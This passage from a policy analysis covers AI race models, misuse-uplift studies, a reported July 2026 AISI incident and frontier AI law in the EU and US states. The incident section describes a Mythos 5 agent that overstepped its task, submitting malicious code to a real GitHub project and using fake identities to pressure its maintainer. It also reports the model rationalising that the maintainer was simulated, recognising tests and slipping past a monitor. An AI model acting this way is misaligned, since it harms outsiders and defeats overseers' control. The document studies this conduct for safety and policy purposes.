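Gan removes the two forces one at a time. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. It falls further, to 6 percent, if each company also counts all the danger it creates. When the forces are removed in this order, the prize accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule.

In the other order, making each company count all the damage lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the prize for speed then closes the rest of the gap, which is only 39 percent of the total. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the damage will run three times the risk for any given gain, including the prize.

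If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second. Averaging the two orders gives 65 percent in the high-risk case and 44 percent in the low-risk case. So in this model, a policy that only made companies answer for the damage they risk would reduce racing considerably, but much of it would remain. Liability law might be such a policy, although nobody could collect damages after an irreversible takeover.

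### One company's restraint, and audits without a speed limit

Suppose one of the three companies cuts its research share to the level of the common rule and the others choose their own. The others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The proportion is only slightly higher for a milder cut. If one company cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do, which is about 30 percent of the possible reduction.

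When one company slows down, its rivals may not slow down even partially. Gan finds that, near the starting point, rivals slow down only if the prize is large relative to the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is small. The main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others.

In Gan's model, the White House Accord of September 2026 could lower the risk only through safety effort, since it sets no limit on speed. If every company had a safety share of 25 percent, five times the usual level, the risk from the race would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Racing companies undo part of the benefit of the higher safety share by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because safer AI makes hurrying less dangerous. If audits instead made safety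 research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

This response is probably too strong. A company that uses 75 percent of its computing power for research and 25 percent for safety has none left to serve customers. That doesn't matter in the model, because a company's payoff there doesn't include revenue from customers, but real companies need that revenue. The model also leaves out what auditors might catch, such as a system that has already begun to evade its developer. Even with these objections, the model supports the narrower finding that audits give a company no reason to stop worrying about its rivals.

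Gan also finds that if every company published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule without being ordered to. In practice, a company could regain a head start by delaying publication or keeping its best work private. Foreign rivals would also read the results.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop. The post supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this means an average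 risk of roughly 1 percent a month. The post gives all these figures "for the sake of example", and its writers say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The figures are hard to reconcile. If each of three companies adds 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard grows by 0.03 a month and reaches 0.51, equivalent to a 40 percent probability, after 17 months. But the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and caps would presumably lengthen it. The post estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a capped takeoff might last up to 30 months. Over 30 months, three companies at 1 percent a month would run a combined risk of 59 percent. For the total to be 40 percent, each would have to average about 0.57 percent a month. If the 1 percent is instead the total for all three, the risk over 30 months is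 26 percent, which is too low.

The scenario is consistent if the caps make development safer without slowing it. That is possible, because a cap on risk also rewards a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design. Gan, however, used the same two figures to set the productivity of safety research in a model of a pause. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and worked out how fast safety knowledge must grow for that to be true. The hazard's halving time of eight months therefore comes from an illustrative guess about risk caps, not from an experiment.

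The results also depend on the assumption of a 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan mentions that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though those answers don't assume a fast takeoff. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, companies in the model race even without a prize, because impatience and each company's neglect of the danger to the others are enough to push research above half of computing power. Even at a risk of 5 percent, the companies would still gain jointly from going a little slower, but much less. The surveyed figures therefore imply a far smaller benefit from a common rule than the fall from 75 to 6 percent suggests.

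The length of the takeoff matters less. Doubling it to 36 months barely changes the main comparison, with a risk of 4 percent under a common rule. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of the prize makes companies settle at a 50 percent research share, and with the original prize they race at the maximum speed the model allows.

### What a single year of delay could buy

Few people expect the United States to delay AI by more than four years while other countries continue developing it, so the row of the table that limits the delay to 12 months may be more relevant. In that row, the common rule lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

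That rule changes how fast companies go but leaves their safety share at 5 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single regulated company, uses a year's delay differently. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, that path takes one eighth of the total instead of one half, and the rest can keep working on safety. The risk falls to 8 percent, even though Gan assumes less productive safety research here than in the main scenario. However, customers get nothing for the first two years.

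The same paper tests whether a government could guarantee both a hazard of no more than about 1 percent a month and a delay of no more than a year. The final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months to do this and also build the models. Gan concludes that no policy can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

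In a third version, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the computing power for safety research comes from customers rather than from capability research, so every new model still arrives on its original date. If customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of services. A requirement to do more safety research might thus reduce the risk a fair amount without any delay, as long as the company doesn't respond by racing harder. The model has only one company, so it doesn't include racing.

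### Models that reach other conclusions

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. In Gan's model of the race, such a pause could not last without enforcement, because each company picks one research share for the whole takeoff and would always gain by picking a higher one. Companies that can watch each other and react may behave differently.

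In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capability is above it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard, averaged in a suitable way, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either outcome can persist. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which they use in one illustration, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

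In this model, greater danger makes voluntary restraint easier, because each firm keeps to the safe pace for fear of setting off a race that would probably ruin both. A law would add most at intermediate levels of danger, where both firms prefer the safe pace but neither can reach it by slowing down alone. These results depend on safety not having fallen too far behind. If it has, the leading firm would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it keeps racing even when the danger is high.

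Secrecy makes restraint harder because if firms can see only what their rivals have released, one can build a lead in private before the others react. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the lag between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. This is an argument for making companies disclose their internal models, but it conflicts with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information adds to the danger. The findings differ because competitors in the older model use the information once, to decide how many corners to cut, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's can use it to punish a rival that breaks away.

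An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), complicates the case for disclosure. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that all further risk ends when both have stopped. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is stable again.

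The number of competitors matters in most of these models, but the details differ. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, since firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. The school also reports that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, rivals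 also slow down when one company cuts back sharply, but too little for one company's example to replace a rule.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology, with no race to build it. Society doesn't know whether the technology will prove disastrous, but becomes more confident that it won't as time passes without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, since some industries may be unable to switch back. Firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this. Where that isn't feasible, a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough. If the technology improves faster, it can be best to adopt it more slowly, because misuse does more damage as its abilities grow.

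The result assumes that society learns at the same rate however widely people use the technology. If people discover dangers mainly through use, they learn less by waiting. Gan cites the economist Joshua Gans, who finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption.

### When delay raises the risk

In Gan's race model, delay helps only by increasing safety knowledge. At full speed, a further month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure to models already in use. If safety knowledge stopped growing, delay would only lengthen exposure, so slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely at every speed. A pause during which researchers learn nothing is therefore the clearest case of a harmful rule. However, Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so researchers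 would still learn something during a pause even if all chips were used to serve customers.

Delay can also raise the risk when knowledge is growing. If every model were equally dangerous, and training a stronger one added no danger, a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure. This result depends partly on counting risk only until the takeoff ends, on the view that an AI that surpasses human scientists and is still under control could help keep its successors safe. If the danger continued after the takeoff, a faster takeoff would not end it, and the case for delay would be stronger.

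Delaying AI may let other dangers accumulate. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan also cites, show that faster technological progress can lower total risk over time when staying at the current level of technology is itself unsafe. For example, better AI might help stop a pandemic. None of the race models above includes such a benefit.

### What the models leave unmeasured

The results can be used as values for a rule's effectiveness against loss of control in the previous section's formula, where the invented example used 10 percent. In the 75 percent scenario, the common rule cuts the risk by 92 percent, the common rule with a one-year limit by 37 percent, and the 25 percent safety share without a speed limit by 29 percent. But these reductions apply to a law that covers every relevant developer and that all of them obey. Companies would still be tempted to cheat, because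 one that secretly went faster would improve its odds of winning even if the others complied.

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so before a catastrophe. Researchers can count the flaws that a new technique finds in an AI model, but they can't convert that count into a monthly chance of losing control. Legislators therefore can't use a race model to settle whether a year of delay is worth having, though those who disagree can use it to work out whether they differ over the danger, the progress of safety research or the behaviour of rivals.

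The economic models are even less useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger depends on what outsiders do with an AI model once they have it. A common rule on speed would delay the arrival of an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen. Whether the delay saved lives would depend on how governments, laboratories and DNA suppliers used the extra time, which the economic models don't cover.

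## Experiments and risk models on how AI could cause mass harm

Researchers can measure part of what outsiders could do with an AI model by giving people the same tasks with and without it, or by giving the tasks to AI agents working alone. The results mostly inform one factor in the calculation, baseline risk. A large uplift from the model means there is risk for a rule to remove, but finding out whether the rule would remove it requires a different experiment.

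### Biological weapons

For a biological attack to kill many people, someone has to want to carry it out, choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, and release it without being discovered first. The disease then has to spread faster than health services can contain it. A law on AI can restrict the help models give with choosing a pathogen, making it and planning the attack. Other laws can require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, or can fund vaccines and early detection of outbreaks.

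OpenAI's o3 did well on the virology troubleshooting test, but according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, this left it unclear whether a novice could turn a model's answers into laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models.

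The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

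Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

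Almost everyone had expected more participants to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without language models and 27 percent with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. As the weeks went by, participants in the experiment who had models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source.

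The low success rates also made the trial less informative than its designers had planned. They had assumed that 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So it is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

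The uplift is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. Models may help most with reading, planning and analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, also reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at evading the screening of DNA orders. A legal duty to screen orders may therefore work less well against people with AI than against people without it.

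### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

Laboratory skill is one of six parameters that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses to estimate the danger from a lone attacker. Its author, Luca Righetti, was then at the research group GovAI and was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. The other five parameters are the number of people of a given type, the share of them that something would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first few separately for biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

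In the main scenario, AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The share of people who could make a virus rises from about 1 to 11 percent among science and engineering graduates and from about 20 to 40 percent among biologists with doctorates, increasing the total from 89,000 to 981,000 people. Righetti also assumes that people without a biology doctorate become twice as likely to try, though they remain less likely to do so than the biologists. An attack still has a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people.

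| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Righetti's plausible range for the second column is 0.15 to 13 percent. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of people who would try, which laboratory trials cannot measure. He estimates it at between 1 and 30 in 100 million a year.

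In the Active Site trial, the group with AI models did 1.4 points worse than the other group, with a rough 95 percent interval from 10 points worse to 7 points better. Righetti's scenario involves a ten-point rise, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it, especially since Active Site supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about how much AI can help trained biologists, who were not in the trial.

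Righetti's estimate helps set the baseline risk, but it assumes no further precautions, so it is higher than a baseline that includes the safeguards companies already use. By the same estimate, a rule on AI models that removed all of AI's help would cut the risk by 85 percent, from 1.0 to 0.15 percent, and could do no more because the risk was already 0.15 percent before AI's help. A rule on DNA orders could reduce that 0.15 percent as well.

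### Why uplift is not effectiveness

To measure how well a safeguard works, a trial needs a group that uses the protected model and tries to get around the protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15 percent with an unprotected model, and 8 percent with the same model behind the safeguards that a law requires. The safeguards then remove seven of the ten percentage points that the model added. But if a third of would-be attackers can get an equally good unprotected model elsewhere, the average success rate falls only from 15 to 10.3 percent, a reduction of less than a third.

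Active Site tested only unprotected models, so its trial provides no evidence about safeguards. Some evidence comes from open-weight protein models, another kind of AI. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether developers can make these models safer by leaving dangerous data out of their training. This worked, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model, so its effectiveness depends on the attacker's skill.

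The comparison group also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 527 teams that compares an unreleased model with the internet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, which was already available. Comparing with the internet measures everything AI adds, while comparing with Kimi K3 measures what one more release adds, which is closer to what blocking that release could prevent. However, Reflection's trial was too small to give a significant result and involved only writing plans, not laboratory work.

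### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to choose a target, break in, move through the network and do damage. To cause mass harm, the damage must also reach something many people depend on, such as electricity or hospitals, and last long enough to hurt them. A law on AI can limit who may use the most capable models and require developers to watch for misuse. Other laws can require operators of important systems to secure them and fix known flaws quickly.

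Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, to separate out the harm that criminals would do without AI. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many attacks go unreported, and the $500 billion estimate also includes spending on defence.

The calculation estimates what AI can do from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to finish the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Models also get further with more computing power, with no sign yet of a limit, so a test that caps computing power can understate what a well-funded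 attacker could do.

AISI also has a simulation of an industrial control system, which is closer to the kind of target whose failure could hurt many people. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The simulation has no active defences, so this result is a poor guide to how the model would perform against a defended network. AISI is now building harder simulations that include active defences.

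Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added harm from such a model below $1 billion a year would require limiting its effective availability to attackers to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if the model were open to the public. This implies that open access would add about $67 billion in harm a year, or 13 percent of the harm that happens anyway. They chose most of the inputs themselves, as illustrations.

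Even if the $67 billion were right, it would not be an estimate of catastrophic risk, because it could consist entirely of frauds and ransoms too small to meet California's threshold of $1 billion in a single incident. In the calculation, AI can increase the number of attacks and their chance of success, but the damage from each successful attack stays constant. This leaves out the possibility that AI makes one attack far worse than any before. Even if such an attack were included, averaging could obscure it, since a 1 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack adds only $10 billion to the expected yearly harm. A comparison based on expected harm could therefore favor a rule against ordinary fraud over one that protects the power grid.

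The 1.5 percent is a target for effectiveness, and no one has shown that any safeguard meets it. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know, including how often identity checks let the wrong customers through, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft. Restricting access can also cancel some of its own benefit, because defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Smaller organisations without access still had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws.

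### Loss of control: the AISI incident

Loss of control could begin with an AI system taking an action that nobody authorised. The system would then have to reach beyond its intended environment and avoid notice or resist attempts to stop it. To cause mass harm, it would also need money, computers or influence on a large scale. A law could require companies to test for such behaviour, restrict and monitor what their systems can reach, report incidents, and keep a reliable way to shut systems down.

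In July 2026 the first of these steps happened during a test at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most they could do. In ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

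In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent that was stuck on the challenge submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project on GitHub. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended all the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm.

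AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 may also have mistakenly thought the maintainer wasn't real, since it had described the maintainer as a "persona" invented for the exercise. If that mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

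Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. When a task involves more text than a model can handle at once, the model continues from a summary of its work so far. They made such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task from this summary, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses to its actions. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

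The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 prepared or carried out an attack. It did so in every run, even with all 16. They did change its answers when the researchers asked it directly about an attack. After about four clarifications, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary's 16 clarifications prevented most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs (12 percent), which is a high rate for attacks on strangers. Someone also has to think of such a prohibition in advance. The experiment did not test whether the prohibition would work better if it came from the user or the developer, as instructions normally do.

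Mythos 5 gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers to a direct question, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often have such files. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning got tasks finished, but they could not check because they had no access to the training.

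The same team then tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 percent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack mainly because of practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

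### Anthropic's account and what the incident implies for a rule

Anthropic's own analysis found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, Kumari reports. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably have missed one of the incidents in earlier tests, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In those tests, which Anthropic investigated, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

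These studies raise the calculation's estimate of how often AI systems take the early steps towards loss of control, but they do not provide a probability of mass harm. Mythos 5 was trying to solve a puzzle, no agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment, and AISI could stop every run as soon as it noticed. Not all tests find misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. But models from OpenAI, Meta and Google have also attacked real targets, as in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

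A legal duty to pass tests like AISI's before release might not remove the behaviour, because some models recognise the tests. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test. If they are just better at spotting a test, scores could improve steadily under a testing requirement while the risk stayed the same.

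Duties to contain and monitor agents look more promising, since they don't depend on the model's intentions. AISI has adopted containment and monitoring for its own work, with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The effectiveness of these measures is still unmeasured, but researchers could estimate it by replaying the incident with different monitors and counting the attacks that get through. The duties would also have to cover testing and internal use, because the version of Mythos 5 that attacked the project was never on sale.

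### Manipulation and concentration of power

Evidence on two other pathways is much thinner. AI could deceive or pressure people on a scale large enough to start a war or bring down a government. Randomised trials have measured how well language models persuade people about politics, but many steps separate a changed opinion from mass harm, and many other things influence whether people act. The fake identities in the AISI incident, which were aimed at one person and failed, show that an agent may try to manipulate someone without being asked to.

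AI could also help a small group seize power or keep it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, that check would weaken. Anterola and colleagues mention that automated AI research could worsen concentration of power, but they do not model this danger. California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover a bloodless seizure of power by people whose AI followed their instructions. Rules about who may give orders to the most capable systems could lower this risk. However, the government itself might be the group that seizes power, and a law that gives officials more control over AI could then increase the danger.

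## What American and European law already requires

As of December 2026, frontier developers that sell in both Europe and the United States are subject to one European regulation and two state laws, California's SB 53 and Connecticut's whistleblower protections. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has added nothing to these laws, and the federal government relies on executive orders, a voluntary accord and older powers that Congress created for other purposes.

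Only the European law gives a regulator explicit power to order a dangerous frontier model off the market. The American state laws mostly require a company to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report serious incidents.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market or public safety, and can spread at scale. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage.

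The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This would matter if developers found ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing power, because the American state laws would not cover those models.

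Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects this work to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter rules, but not from these duties.

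The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. The company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's dangers and safeguards, normally before release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

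The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days if its model is involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of the model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way.

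### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

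Article 101 backs up these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times what California can seek for a single violation.

The Act sets no timetable for moving from a request for documents to a recall, so it is unclear how fast the Commission could act against a model that was already doing harm. The Commission also has few people for the work. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team.

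The duties may not cover models that a company never releases, because they apply to models on the EU market. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a product for customers, with an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that this exception applies. Signatories to the Code are supposed to manage risk throughout development, which helps more with models headed for release than with models that will stay inside the company.

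The EU's decision to delay parts of the AI Act is mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security. "High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. The Omnibus did not delay the duties in Article 55 or the Commission's power to enforce them.

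### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor found the original version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act too vague. The state rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law closely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois passed a third version in July. All three states define catastrophic risk the same way and use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for a large developer, $500 million in yearly revenue.

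| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
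| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main requirement in each state is a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. In it, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risk from models its own staff use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another schedule it arranges, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

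A company that breaks its own plan can face a penalty, but it may also change the plan. SB 53's text, which AGORA reproduces, gives a developer 30 days to publish a major change along with a justification. A company under pressure from rivals could therefore weaken its safeguards lawfully, as long as it explained why. The disclosure would at least let the public and competitors see that standards were slipping.

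The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have its best model stolen without having to report it under these provisions, although the Code of Practice would give a signatory five days to tell the AI Office. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts as an incident. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

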